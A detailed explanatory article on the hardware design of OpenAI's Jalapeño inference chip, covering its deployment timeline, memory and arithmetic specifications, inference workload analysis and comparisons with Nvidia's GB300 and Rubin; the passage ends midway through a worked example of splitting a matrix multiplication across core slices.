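# The hardware design of OpenAI's Jalapeño inference processor

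## What Jalapeño is and what running a language model demands of a chip

Jalapeño is OpenAI's first chip, a processor for running large language models, the kind of AI system behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI did the core design, as Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* reported. Broadcom, an American semiconductor company, turned that design into silicon and supplied the networking technology, and the electronics manufacturer Celestica contributes boards and racks. Jalapeño is an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), a chip built for one kind of work, in this case inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers. OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and other suppliers for training, the separate computation that creates a model.

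The two companies announced the chip on 24 June 2026. OpenAI disclosed the architecture and the first test results on 25 August, at the Hot Chips engineering conference. OpenAI has no plans to sell Jalapeño. Richard Ho, who leads its hardware program, told Axios that the company's own need for it was too great (*OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*).

As of December 2026, deployment has just begun, and accounts of its pace do not fully agree. In August, OpenAI expected to deploy a limited number of systems by the end of the year and more in 2027. That same month, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI would have only engineering samples (early chips made for testing) for some time. A week later, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that Broadcom had started shipping Jalapeño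 and that 1.3 gigawatts of it should go into service in 2027, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The industry measures the size of data centers by the electricity they draw.

On 1 December, The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips* reported that OpenAI was negotiating to put about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips in a data center it would lease from SB Energy. SB Energy is majority-owned by SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI. The fullest public summary, Faisal's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its Custom Jalapeno Chips* (2026), says that the site is near Austin, Texas, that OpenAI is also discussing other sites, and that the chips will not ship in large quantities until late 2027. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Sina Finance's *OpenAI 商谈将其"Jalapeño"AI 芯片部署至* (2026), a Chinese news flash, attributes the late-2027 date to one unnamed person.

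That date fits Tan's 1.3 gigawatts only if most of the year's chips arrive in the last months of the year. Otherwise, either the date or the figure is wrong, or the schedule slipped during the autumn. Tan warned on the same call that customers may not be able to install chips as fast as Broadcom ships them. OpenAI rates each chip package at 700 watts, so 300 megawatts would power about 430,000 of them, or fewer once the building's other equipment is counted. None of these reports describes Jalapeño serving customers. OpenAI says it aims to have 10 gigawatts of its own chips by 2029.

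### The claims of 24 June

OpenAI (2026) presented Jalapeño in June as "a blank-slate design for modern LLM [large language model] inference", in contrast to general-purpose accelerators adapted from earlier AI work. The company drew on what it knew of its own models and the software that serves them, but said the chip would also run other developers' language models. It said the architecture reduces data movement and balances compute, memory and networking so that none of them holds up the rest. As a result, according to OpenAI, real workloads run "much closer to theoretical peak performance", and early testing indicated that performance per watt would be "substantially better than current state-of-the-art". OpenAI also aimed to match the throughput of the leading accelerators while answering nearly as fast as the quickest specialized systems.

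OpenAI had published little evidence of Jalapeño's performance in June. Engineering samples were running in the laboratory at the intended clock frequency and power, and the models running on them included GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark, one of OpenAI's Codex coding models. OpenAI was still measuring final performance and promised a technical report. It gave no memory size, arithmetic rate, power figure or benchmark, and it did not name the state of the art that Jalapeño was supposed to beat. Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, remarked on the same day how little the firms had disclosed.

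Outsiders could not check the claims without those figures. The important claim is performance per watt, because high utilization, even if true, would say little about efficiency. A chip with a modest peak can run close to that peak constantly and still do less work per watt than a faster chip that is idle half the time.

OpenAI published much of the missing information in August, including tests on three public models and the main specifications. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* lists 216 gigabytes of memory, up to 15.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and a peak of 13.4 quadrillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. According to the article, these figures barely look impressive next to Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra. If Jalapeño is nonetheless ahead, it must be largely because the chip can use more of its peak performance. How much it can use depends on what running a language model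 requires.

### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a user pastes in a long document and asks for a summary. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model itself is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies those lists by large tables of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training has fixed. Each layer also contains an attention step, through which a token draws on the tokens before it. For every token the layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v, each of them a short list of numbers. It then compares the current query with the key of every token so far and mixes the values according to how well they match:

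output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, with aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

Here d is the length of a key, and the weights aⱼ add up to one.

In the first stage, called prefill, the chip already has the whole prompt, so it can process all the prompt's tokens through a layer together. It fetches each weight from memory once and applies it to thousands of tokens, so the speed of its multipliers limits how fast prefill runs.

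Prefill produces the first token of the answer, along with keys and values for every prompt token in every layer. All later tokens need these keys and values, so the chip stores them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them each time. Each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. In a common design, the cache takes 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number for each token, where the 2 counts one key and one value. A hypothetical model with 64 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128 and one byte per number needs about 131 kilobytes per token, or roughly one gigabyte for a prompt of 8,000 tokens.

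The model generates the rest of the answer one token at a time, in a stage called decode, because each token depends on the one before it. Every new token passes through all the layers, so it needs all the weights in use. A large model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes, far more than the small, fast memory on a typical processor can hold, so the processor reads them from separate memory chips one layer at a time. By the time it finishes the last layer, it no longer holds the first layer's weights and must fetch them again for the next token. It must also reread the KV cache, which has grown by one token. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes prefill as compute-intensive and decode as constrained more by memory bandwidth.

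### The roofline, and why operators batch

A simple model makes the difference between the stages measurable. Let P be a chip's peak arithmetic rate, B its memory bandwidth, and I the number of operations that a task performs for each byte it reads. The best speed the chip can reach is then

attainable rate = min(P, B × I)

Plotted against I, this bound rises and then goes flat, so engineers call it the roofline. The bend is at I = P/B. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of tasks to the left of the bend, and the multipliers limit those to the right.

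An invented chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second and a bandwidth of 5 terabytes per second has its bend at 200 operations per byte. In this example, it runs the 64-layer model from above, which has 100 billion weights of one byte each. Each weight requires two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. This count leaves out the arithmetic inside attention. Prefill of 8,000 tokens performs 1.6 quadrillion operations on 100 gigabytes of weights, or 16,000 operations per byte. That is far to the right of the bend, and prefill takes 1.6 seconds at full arithmetic speed. Decode for one user performs two operations per byte. It takes about 20 milliseconds per token, nearly all of it spent reading weights, and the multipliers work at 1 percent of their peak. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 20 seconds.

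Jalapeño's roofline bends at about 870 operations per byte with 4-bit numbers and about 220 with 8-bit numbers, based on the peak figures from August. Decoding for a single user performs far fewer operations per byte than either.

The remedy is batching. If the chip decodes for many users at the same time, each weight it fetches serves all of them. The KV caches work differently: every user has a separate one, and the chip has to read them all. With one gigabyte of cache per user, the invented chip behaves like this:

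| Users in the batch | Data read per pass | Time per pass | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users | Share of peak arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 101 GB | 20 ms | 50 | 50 | 1% |
| 10 | 110 GB | 22 ms | 45 | 455 | 9% |
| 50 | 150 GB | 30 ms | 33 | 1,667 | 33% |
| 100 | 200 GB | 40 ms | 25 | 2,500 | 50% |

Going from one user to a hundred multiplies total output by fifty and halves each user's speed. If the chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, a hundred users also fill it, so both capacity and bandwidth limit the batch. Real systems have delays that are not included in the table. For instance, a new request may have to wait for a place in the batch, and its prefill can delay everyone else's decode.

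Operators choose a point along this curve. A company summarizing documents overnight would choose the bottom row. An AI agent does better near the top, because it takes many steps in sequence and waits for the model at each one. A single speed figure for an inference chip therefore means little, so OpenAI compared Jalapeño with its rivals over a range of operating points.

### Models too large for one chip

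In a dense model, like the invented one, every token uses every weight. Many large models now use a mixture of experts instead, in which part of each layer consists of many smaller sub-networks (the experts) and a router picks a few of them for each token. This lets the model store a great deal while computing each token with only a small part of it. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT‑OSS 120B, one of the three in the August tests, contains mixture-of-experts blocks.

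For a single user, this greatly reduces how much decode has to read. If a layer has 256 experts and the router picks 8 per token, the chip reads about 3 percent of the experts' weights. In a batch, most of that reduction disappears because different users' tokens go to different experts. If the router chose at random, b tokens would use a fraction 1 − (1 − 8/256)ᵇ of the experts, or 64 percent for 32 tokens and 96 percent for 100. With 100 users, the chip therefore reads almost all the experts' weights, but each expert has only about three tokens to work on. The invented chip needs 100 tokens per weight to reach its bend. To give every expert that many, the operator would have to decode for 3,200 users at once, and their caches alone would fill 3.2 terabytes.

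No single chip has that much memory, and often the weights do not fit either. Tom's Hardware puts a one-trillion-parameter model at about half a terabyte in 4-bit form, more than twice what one Jalapeño package holds. The operator has to split the model across several chips, and there are two common ways to do it.

Tensor parallelism splits each matrix of weights into parts and gives every chip one part. All the chips work on the same token and read their parts at the same time, so each token takes less time. But each chip produces only a partial result, and the chips have to exchange and combine these results before the model can continue, typically twice per layer. On ten chips, the reading time for one user of the invented 100-billion-weight model falls from 20 milliseconds to 2. With 64 layers, there are 128 exchanges per token. If each takes 10 microseconds, they add 1.3 milliseconds,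 and the user gets about 300 tokens per second instead of the 500 that reading time alone would allow. On a hundred chips, reading takes 0.2 milliseconds but the exchanges still take 1.3, so ten times the hardware gives little more than twice the speed.

Expert parallelism keeps each expert whole and places different experts on different chips. The network sends each token's data to the chips that hold its chosen experts and then returns the results. Each expert can process tokens from many users together, which a mixture-of-experts model needs to use its weights efficiently. The traffic is less regular than in tensor parallelism, and if too many tokens are sent to the same expert, its chip falls behind and the others wait. Operators often combine the two methods. Jalapeño's network provides more bandwidth for tensor-parallel traffic than for expert-parallel traffic.

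These waits explain much of the gap between a chip's specifications and its actual performance. Tom's Hardware calculates that 128 Jalapeño chips have enough combined bandwidth to read the whole trillion-parameter model more than 2,000 times per second, but actual inference falls far short of that rate. OpenAI also points to the time processing units spend idle while data moves between cores and chips. So the June claim about reduced data movement covers both traffic between a chip and its memory and traffic among chips, and a design could handle one well and the other badly.

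### Several tokens from one pass

Speculative decoding addresses the problem in software. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, or, in multi-token prediction (MTP), an extra prediction layer added to the large model guesses them. The large model then checks all the guesses in one pass, much as it would process a very short prompt. It keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and supplies the next token itself. With a suitable acceptance rule, the answers follow the same probabilities as those of ordinary decoding.

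If the draft proposes k tokens and the large model accepts each with probability a, independently of the others, one pass yields on average

(1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a)

tokens. Four guesses with an acceptance rate of 80 percent give about 3.4 tokens per pass. For a single user this is close to free, because the multipliers were 99 percent idle and the weights had to come from memory anyway. In a large batch the gain shrinks: spare arithmetic is scarcer there, and the chip wastes some of it on every rejected guess. With a mixture-of-experts model the extra tokens may also call on extra experts, which the chip must then read.

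A system that uses the technique can look several times faster than the same system without it, which matters for any comparison between chips. Shan and colleagues report that Jalapeño ran the August tests with single-token prediction, the ordinary decoding method.

### Why the industry counts tokens per joule

A watt is one joule per second, so tokens per second per watt equal tokens per joule, and "performance per watt" in this field usually means the number of tokens a system produces per unit of energy. Batching greatly increases that number. If the invented chip drew a steady 1,000 watts, it would produce 0.05 tokens per joule for one user and 2.5 for a hundred. A real chip draws less power when its multipliers are idle, so the true gap is smaller. A figure for tokens per joule is of little use without the response speed, which OpenAI acknowledges by comparing systems "at a matched user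 experience".

Tokens per joule is a natural measure of efficiency for an operator that cannot get more power. A data center has a fixed electrical supply, and a larger grid connection or a new site can take years. Until then, its output in tokens per second is its power multiplied by the tokens it generates per joule. At 2.5 tokens per joule, 100 megawatts yield 250 million tokens per second, and a chip twice as efficient would yield 500 million from the same connection. According to CRN, Tan cited the availability of data center sites as one reason for Broadcom's cautious forecast, so the shortage is already limiting chip sales.

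The measure doesn't account for cost. An efficient chip can still produce expensive tokens if it costs too much or is housed in a building financed on bad terms. According to Faisal, the lenders in the SB Energy talks were discussing interest rates in the high teens. The result also depends on which power figure is used. OpenAI divides by the rated power of the chip package alone, while the headline chart from Shan and colleagues divides by all-in utility power, which includes the rest of the data center.

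## The package: one large compute die, six memory stacks and an I/O chiplet

Each Jalapeño package holds eight pieces of silicon on a common base. The 700-watt rating in OpenAI's efficiency figures is for one whole package. The largest piece is the compute die, which does the arithmetic and is made by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Next to it are six stacks of HBM4, the fourth main generation of high-bandwidth memory, according to TrendForce's *OpenAI Debuts Jalapeño AI Inference Chip, with Samsung Reportedly Supplying HBM4* (2026). The eighth piece is an I/O chiplet, a small die that connects the package to other chips.

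An HBM4 stack is a pile of memory dies with vertical wires running through them, and exchanges data through 2,048 pins. Six stacks therefore need 12,288 data wires to the compute die, far more than an ordinary circuit board could fit between neighboring chips. Jalapeño uses TSMC's CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) packaging, which mounts the pieces on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring. The interposer sits on a larger substrate with the contacts for the circuit board. Because the interposer's wires are only millimeters long, moving a bit over them takes much less energy than fetching it from memory elsewhere on the board.

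The I/O chiplet has 32 lanes of SerDes, circuits that turn data into a fast serial stream to send it over longer wires. Shan and colleagues report that 24 lanes provide 600 gigabytes per second within a rack and the other eight provide 200 gigabytes per second between racks. They label the lanes "800G", but those totals imply 200 gigabits per second per lane. OpenAI confirmed that link speed at Hot Chips, according to Tom's Hardware. SerDes circuits gain little from a newer manufacturing process, and on the compute die they would take space from the multipliers. The chiplet uses TSMC's N3E process, and the compute die uses N3P, a later refinement of the same 3-nanometer generation. Nvidia also moved its SerDes circuits to chiplets in Rubin, the successor to its Blackwell processors (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin*).

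A PCIe Gen 5 link connects the package to its host, an ordinary x86 server processor. Even at the full width of 16 lanes, such a link carries only about 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, 1/240 of Jalapeño's memory bandwidth. At that rate, filling the package's memory would take more than three and a half seconds. That is fast enough for loading a model once and serving it for days, but far too slow for supplying weights that the chip needs at every token.

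### A die at the reticle limit

Shilov in June and Shan and colleagues in August described Jalapeño as reticle-sized, meaning about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The machine shines light through a patterned plate, the reticle, and lenses shrink the image onto a silicon wafer. One exposure covers at most 26 by 33 millimeters, or 858 square millimeters. OpenAI has not published the chip's exact area.

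Nvidia gets past the limit by joining two dies. It says Blackwell Ultra, the processor in its GB300 systems, consists of two reticle-sized dies with a 10-terabyte-per-second connection between them. Rubin also has two. Jalapeño has only one compute die, so data inside a package never has to cross between compute dies, but a model that needs more silicon than one die offers has to use the network sooner.

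Large dies are expensive partly because of defects. Tiny flaws land on a wafer more or less at random, and a larger die is more likely to catch one. In the simplest model, the share of flawless dies is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the die's area and D the average number of defects per unit of area. Suppose D is 0.1 per square centimeter, an invented but realistic value. Then 42 percent of reticle-sized dies are flawless, compared with 81 percent of dies a quarter that size. A standard 300-millimeter wafer has room for about 60 reticle-sized dies, so about 25 of them would be perfect.

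The manufacturer can still use some of the other 35, because much of an AI processor consists of identical blocks. It can switch off a faulty block and use the rest of the die, which engineers call harvesting. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI built this into Jalapeño for both cores and channels (presumably the channels to memory). As an example, assume that repeated blocks make up 80 percent of the die and that the chip still meets its specification with any two of them switched off. A die is then usable if the other 20 percent of its area has no defects, which has a probability of 84 percent, and the repeated blocks have at most two, which has a probability of 97 percent. The resulting yield is 81 percent, as good as for the die a quarter the size.

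OpenAI has not said how many blocks can be disabled in a working Jalapeño. Chu and colleagues report that Nvidia's Vera server processor uses 88 of the 91 cores on its die. Tom's Hardware counts 64 core slices in Jalapeño, groups of compute units that each have their own share of the memory, but that could be the number before or after any are disabled. The published memory specifications leave no room for disabled parts. Six stacks of 36 GiB make exactly the 216 GiB that OpenAI lists (a GiB is a binary gigabyte, about 7 percent larger than a decimal one), and the stated bandwidth needs every data pin. A package with a dead memory channel would presumably fall short of at least one figure. This matters when many chips share a model equally, because the slowest chip holds up the others.

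Assembly is also a risk, because a package that fails at this stage can waste working memory. If each piece had a 99 percent chance of surviving assembly, 92 percent of Jalapeño's eight-piece packages would work, compared with 89 percent of Rubin's, which have twelve pieces according to Nvidia.

### Four-bit numbers with a shared scale

ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI's specification slide lists a peak of 13.4 PFLOP/s (quadrillion floating-point operations per second) for the compute die when multiplying MXFP4 numbers together. MX stands for microscaling, a family of number formats that several chip and software companies standardized in 2023. An MXFP4 value has one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction. Its magnitude can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6.

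Most of a model's weights are small fractions, so these eight sizes would be of little use on their own. The format therefore groups values into blocks of 32 and gives each block a scale factor, which is always a power of two. If the largest weight in a block is 0.021, the scale is 1/256. The chip stores that weight as 6 and reads it back as 0.023. A weight of 0.009 in the same block is stored as 2 and read back as 0.0078, and a weight of 0.0007 becomes zero. A large weight can therefore cause small ones to round to zero, but only within its own block. Each block's scale takes 8 bits, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight. MXFP8 works the same way with 8-bit values and much finer steps.

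Nvidia's own 4-bit format, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16 values and a more precise scale. Nvidia says its accuracy is often within about 1 percent of that of 8-bit numbers. A 4-bit operation on an Nvidia chip may therefore be slightly more useful than one on Jalapeño, which a comparison of peak rates doesn't show. Jalapeño also reaches its peak rate only when both the weights and the activations (the intermediate results that the model multiplies by the weights) are in 4-bit form. Rounding activations this coarsely often reduces accuracy more than rounding weights does, and OpenAI has not published a rate for mixed formats.

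It is also unclear what clock speed the peak of 13.4 PFLOP/s is based on. Tom's Hardware reports that the chips in OpenAI's laboratories run at 1.70 gigahertz and that OpenAI plans to raise this to 1.80. OpenAI said in June that its samples already ran at the intended frequency, so it seems to have raised the target since. Shan and colleagues attribute the 13.4 PFLOP/s to B0, a revision of the chip that was still being manufactured in August. If that figure is for 1.80 gigahertz, the same design would peak at about 12.7 PFLOP/s at 1.70. If it is for 1.70, the peak at 1.80 would be about 14.2 PFLOP/s.

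Tom's Hardware gives a peak of 3.4 PFLOP/s for 8-bit numbers in MXFP8, a quarter of the 4-bit rate. The 8-bit rate is more usually half the 4-bit rate, as in Rubin, which reaches 17.5 PFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and 35 PFLOP/s with 4-bit ones. The accounts by ServeTheHome and by Shan and colleagues don't include an 8-bit rate.

An 8-bit rate that is a quarter of the 4-bit rate is plausible. On Blackwell Ultra the ratio is only a third, 5 PFLOP/s against 15, because Nvidia sped up 4-bit arithmetic and left the 8-bit rate as it was in Blackwell. The size of a multiplier also grows roughly with the square of the number of significant digits it handles. An MXFP4 value has two significant binary digits and the more precise kind of MXFP8 value has four, so one 8-bit multiplier needs about as much circuitry as four 4-bit ones. A company that expected to run nearly all its models in 4-bit form would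 have little reason to add more 8-bit circuitry. But Tom's Hardware could also have mislabeled a 16-bit figure, since the original Blackwell does 16-bit arithmetic at a quarter of its 4-bit rate.

If the true rate were half, or 6.7 PFLOP/s, the roofline for 8-bit numbers would bend at about 435 operations per byte instead of 220. Either way, Tom's Hardware overstates the gap to Nvidia by comparing the 3.4 PFLOP/s with 10 PFLOP/s for Blackwell Ultra. Nvidia lists 10 PFLOP/s as the sparse rate, which counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The dense rate, which counts only the operations the chip performs, is 5 PFLOP/s.

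### More bandwidth for each unit of arithmetic

The memory bandwidth follows from the number of pins and their speed:

6 stacks × 2,048 pins × 10 gigabits per second = 122,880 gigabits per second ≈ 15.4 terabytes per second

The arithmetic peak divided by this bandwidth is about 870 operations per byte, the point where the roofline bends. A 4-bit weight occupies half a byte, and each token requires two operations per weight, so a batch of b tokens in a dense layer performs 4b operations per byte of weights. This ratio reaches 870 at about 220 tokens (230 with the block scales included). The same calculation gives about 470 tokens for GB300 and 460 for Rubin.

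A mixture-of-experts model that uses 8 of its 256 experts per token needs a batch 32 times as large, about 7,000 tokens on Jalapeño and almost 15,000 on Rubin. Much of the peak arithmetic capacity of either chip would therefore be idle during decode, though less on Jalapeño.

The table compares single packages and uses dense rates throughout. Nvidia's specification page lists no power rating for Rubin. Chu and colleagues report two standard settings, 1,800 watts for the best efficiency and 2,300 watts for the highest speed. Tom's Hardware also reported the 2,300-watt figure.

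| | Jalapeño | GB300 | Rubin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute dies | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Memory stacks | 6 HBM4 | 8 HBM3E | 8 HBM4 |
| Memory (GiB) | 216 | 288 | 288 |
| Bandwidth (TB/s) | 15.4 | 8 | 19.2 |
| 4-bit peak (PFLOP/s) | 13.4 | 15 | 35 |
| Rated power (W) | 700 | 1,400 | 1,800 or 2,300 |
| 4-bit operations per byte | 870 | 1,875 | 1,820 |
| 4-bit peak per watt (TFLOP/s) | 19.1 | 10.7 | 19.4 or 15.2 |
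| Bandwidth per watt (GB/s) | 22.0 | 5.7 | 10.7 or 8.3 |
| Memory per kilowatt (GiB) | 309 | 206 | 160 or 125 |

Jalapeño has the lowest peak arithmetic rate and the least memory per package. Per watt, it has almost four times GB300's bandwidth but less than twice its arithmetic. Rubin is a fairer comparison because it shares Jalapeño's 3-nanometer generation and type of memory, while GB300 uses an older manufacturing process and older memory. At 1,800 watts, Rubin has half Jalapeño's bandwidth per watt. Shan and colleagues credit Jalapeño with the highest arithmetic rate per watt of the accelerators they compare, but the published figures put Rubin about 2 percent ahead at 1,800 watts. Rubin may not reach its full 35 PFLOP/s at that power, however, because the lower setting trades away some speed.

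The difference in balance comes partly from the layout. OpenAI attached six memory stacks to one compute die, while Nvidia attaches eight to two dies, or four per die. Jalapeño's compute die has about as much multiplier capacity as a Rubin die. A Rubin die runs at 2.38 gigahertz, according to Chu and colleagues, and does 17.5 PFLOP/s, or about 7.4 million operations per clock tick. Jalapeño does between 7.4 and 7.9 million, depending on which clock its peak assumes. Its peak is lower because its clock is slower. A slower clock saves power because the circuits switch less often and can usually run at a lower voltage.

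By a rough estimate, the saved power can go to memory traffic. If reading one bit from HBM4 takes 3 picojoules, an assumed but plausible figure, Jalapeño's memory traffic at full speed would use about 370 watts, more than half the package's rating. Rubin's would use about 460 watts, a quarter of its 1,800-watt rating. These ratings are upper limits, and OpenAI measured no more than 550 watts for Jalapeño in its own tests.

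If both chips reached the same fraction of their peak bandwidth and arithmetic rates, Jalapeño would have about twice Rubin's output per watt in small-batch decode, where bandwidth is the limit. It would lose that lead in prefill, where arithmetic is the limit. Rubin would be ahead in prefill with 8-bit numbers, by about two to one if the figure from Tom's Hardware is right.

Nvidia also advertises 50 PFLOP/s for Rubin, a figure that relies on sparsity and would put Rubin well ahead of Jalapeño in 4-bit arithmetic per watt. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Rubin can skip values close to zero, and that Nvidia measured little loss of accuracy on the benchmarks it chose. Chu and colleagues write that many engineers doubt the feature will work well in practice. The dense figure is safer for comparison because Rubin reaches it regardless of the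 data.

### Getting enough HBM4

OpenAI's design depends on memory that is new and scarce. According to Chu and colleagues, Nvidia first announced Rubin with 13 terabytes per second of bandwidth, then asked memory makers for speeds well above the HBM4 standard to reach 22 terabytes per second. Chu and colleagues expected early shipments to be closer to 20. A copy of Nvidia's rack specifications from July 2026 still implied about 22 per processor, but by October the company listed 19.2. Tom's Hardware reported that volume production of HBM4 had been delayed as Nvidia raised its requirements.

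Rubin's current bandwidth figure implies that Nvidia settled for about 9.4 gigabits per second per pin, slightly less than Jalapeño's 10. If OpenAI had to accept the same speed, Jalapeño's bandwidth would fall by 6 percent to 14.4 terabytes per second, too small a loss to change the comparison with Rubin.

Getting enough memory is the more serious problem. According to TrendForce, the three makers of HBM (Samsung, SK hynix and Micron) have already committed their capacity through 2027, and the shortage reportedly led Nvidia to test versions of its later Rubin Ultra with less memory. OpenAI also competes with Nvidia for TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers and advanced packaging.

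OpenAI has not announced who supplies Jalapeño's memory. TrendForce names Samsung, citing reports in two other outlets, and Shan and colleagues call Samsung the likely supplier. Separately, Samsung may manufacture OpenAI's later processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung*.

Favoring bandwidth has left OpenAI more exposed to the memory shortage. Jalapeño uses 8.6 memory stacks per kilowatt of rated power, while Rubin uses 4.4 at its efficient setting, so OpenAI must buy almost twice as many stacks for the same amount of power. Filling the Texas site could take up to 2.6 million stacks, six for each of about 430,000 packages.

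## Memory divided among the cores

At Hot Chips, OpenAI described a gap between the speed that memory bandwidth should allow and the speed users get. A rack of 128 Jalapeño chips can read about 2 petabytes per second from its HBM4 (128 × 15.4 terabytes per second), and a trillion-parameter model in 4-bit form takes up about half a terabyte. The rack could therefore read the whole model almost 4,000 times per second and, at one token per pass, give each user almost 4,000 tokens per second. OpenAI put the ceiling lower, at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second per user, and ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI acknowledged its real system falls well below even that.

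Accounts of the talk give this range without the assumptions behind it. They put the rack's bandwidth at "more than" one petabyte per second, and rounding down to one petabyte halves the result. The number format matters just as much:

| Bandwidth of 128 chips | Passes per second, 4-bit weights (0.5 TB) | Passes per second, 8-bit weights (1 TB) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 PB/s | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.97 PB/s | 3,940 | 1,970 |

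OpenAI's range matches the first row exactly. It would also fit 8-bit weights read at between half and full bandwidth. Hot Chips (2026) plans to make the slides free in mid-December, which may settle the question. With speculative decoding, OpenAI's ceiling rises to between 5,000 and 10,000 tokens per second, which implies five tokens per pass. If the draft model makes seven guesses per pass, reaching five tokens requires an acceptance rate of about 86 percent.

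These sums assume that every pass reads the whole model, but generating a token for a single user of a mixture-of-experts model requires reading far less. Kimi K2.5, the trillion-parameter model in OpenAI's tests, uses about 32 billion parameters per token, or 17 gigabytes in 4-bit form. According to OpenAI, Jalapeño's fastest speed on this model was 694 tokens per second for each user, or one token every 1.44 milliseconds. Shan and colleagues mention setups of 8 and 32 chips for large models. Eight chips can read 17 gigabytes in 0.14 milliseconds, and 32 chips can read it in 0.035. If the system was serving one user at the time, reading the weights at full speed would have taken at most a tenth of the 1.44 milliseconds.

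Nvidia's GB300 reached 182 tokens per second in the same comparison, so Jalapeño wastes much less time. But reading weights at full bandwidth still seems to take up less than half of the time Jalapeño needs for each token.

### Why the cores wait

The roofline model includes two limits on performance, arithmetic and memory bandwidth. In *重新设计推理芯片* ("Redesigning the inference chip"), the engineer and blogger zartbot adds a third condition, the stall, in which the multipliers and memory are both idle because data is still in transit. OpenAI blamed stalls on long paths to memory, congestion in shared memory systems, and the overhead of synchronizing the cores.

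The length of the path matters because memory takes time to respond, however much it can deliver once it starts. To keep a memory system busy, the cores must have enough requests outstanding to cover the delay:

data in flight = bandwidth × delay

To sustain Jalapeño's 15.4 terabytes per second with an assumed delay of half a microsecond, the chip must have requests for 7.7 megabytes outstanding at every moment. A large matrix easily supplies that many requests. But if an operator splits a 36-megabyte matrix over 32 chips to speed up decode, each chip has only 1.1 megabytes to read. That takes 0.07 microseconds at full bandwidth, and the first byte arrives only after half a microsecond, so doubling the bandwidth would save almost nothing. The chip can avoid the wait only by requesting the data before the multipliers need it.

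Congestion makes the delay longer and harder to predict. When many cores send requests through the same wires and cache banks, some of the requests have to queue. In the simplest queueing model, a path that is busy for a fraction ρ of the time makes each request wait, on average, for

ρ / (1 − ρ)

times as long as it takes to serve one request. At 50 percent load the wait equals one service time. At 90 percent it equals nine. A shared memory system can therefore run close to its full bandwidth only if its users tolerate long delays, and a person waiting for the next token does not.

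The third problem arises when one core needs another's results, which it must not read until the other core has finished writing them. A global memory fence ensures this by holding cores back until all earlier writes are visible across the chip. According to zartbot, the fence is slow because the cores run independently and the hardware cannot predict when each will reach it, so it has to check them all. All the cores wait for the slowest one. If each of 64 cores is late 1 percent of the time, at least one is late at 47 percent of the fences.

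OpenAI's slide, as quoted by zartbot, also mentioned central units that control access to the network. Hundreds of cores may have to take turns at one such unit before sending anything to another chip.

### Sixty-four slices

Jalapeño's main remedy is to divide the memory. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI paired each of the 64 core slices with its own slice of the HBM so that memory responds after a predictable delay. Dividing the package's totals by 64 gives each slice 3.4 GiB of memory, 240 gigabytes per second of bandwidth and about 210 trillion 4-bit operations per second. The bandwidth per slice is roughly that of a high-end laptop's memory. The division doesn't change the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth, but a request for local data doesn't have to cross the chip or compete with requests from the 63 other slices.

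An HBM4 stack has 32 independent channels, so six stacks have 192, or three for each slice. Because 32 is not divisible by three, a few slices must use channels from two different stacks if the slices are equal.

Tom's Hardware calls the design "NUMA-style". In non-uniform memory access (NUMA), a processor reaches some parts of the memory faster than others. Two-processor servers have worked this way for decades. Each processor has memory attached directly to it and reaches the other's memory over a slower link, but a program can still read any address with an ordinary instruction. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether a Jalapeño core can do that with a distant HBM slice, or whether the slice that holds the data has to send it.

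Two networks connect the slices. One carries only collective operations, in which many cores take part in the same exchange. For example, a broadcast sends one core's data to all the others, and an all-reduce adds together a list of numbers from each core and gives every core the total. Shan and colleagues write that the slices also synchronize over this network. A core waiting for a total cannot continue until the total arrives, so the exchange can keep the cores in step without a separate global fence.

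The other is a general network-on-chip (NoC), which carries traffic that doesn't fit these patterns and connects the cores to the links that lead off the package. The NoC is separate, so irregular traffic such as data arriving from another chip need not delay the collective operations.

### One multiplication, split 64 ways

Little data has to move between slices, as a single matrix multiplication shows. Suppose one chip decodes for one user and has to compute y = Wx, where x is the token's list of 8,192 numbers and W is an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix. In MXFP4, W takes up 35.7 megabytes, including the block scales.

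When the operator loads the model, software cuts W into 64 bands of 128 rows and stores one band in each HBM slice. The collective network then delivers x, which is only 16 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, to all the slices. Each slice reads its band and multiplies it by x, producing 128 of the 8,192 numbers in y. Each band is about 557 kilobytes, so reading it takes 2.3 microseconds at 240 gigabytes per second.

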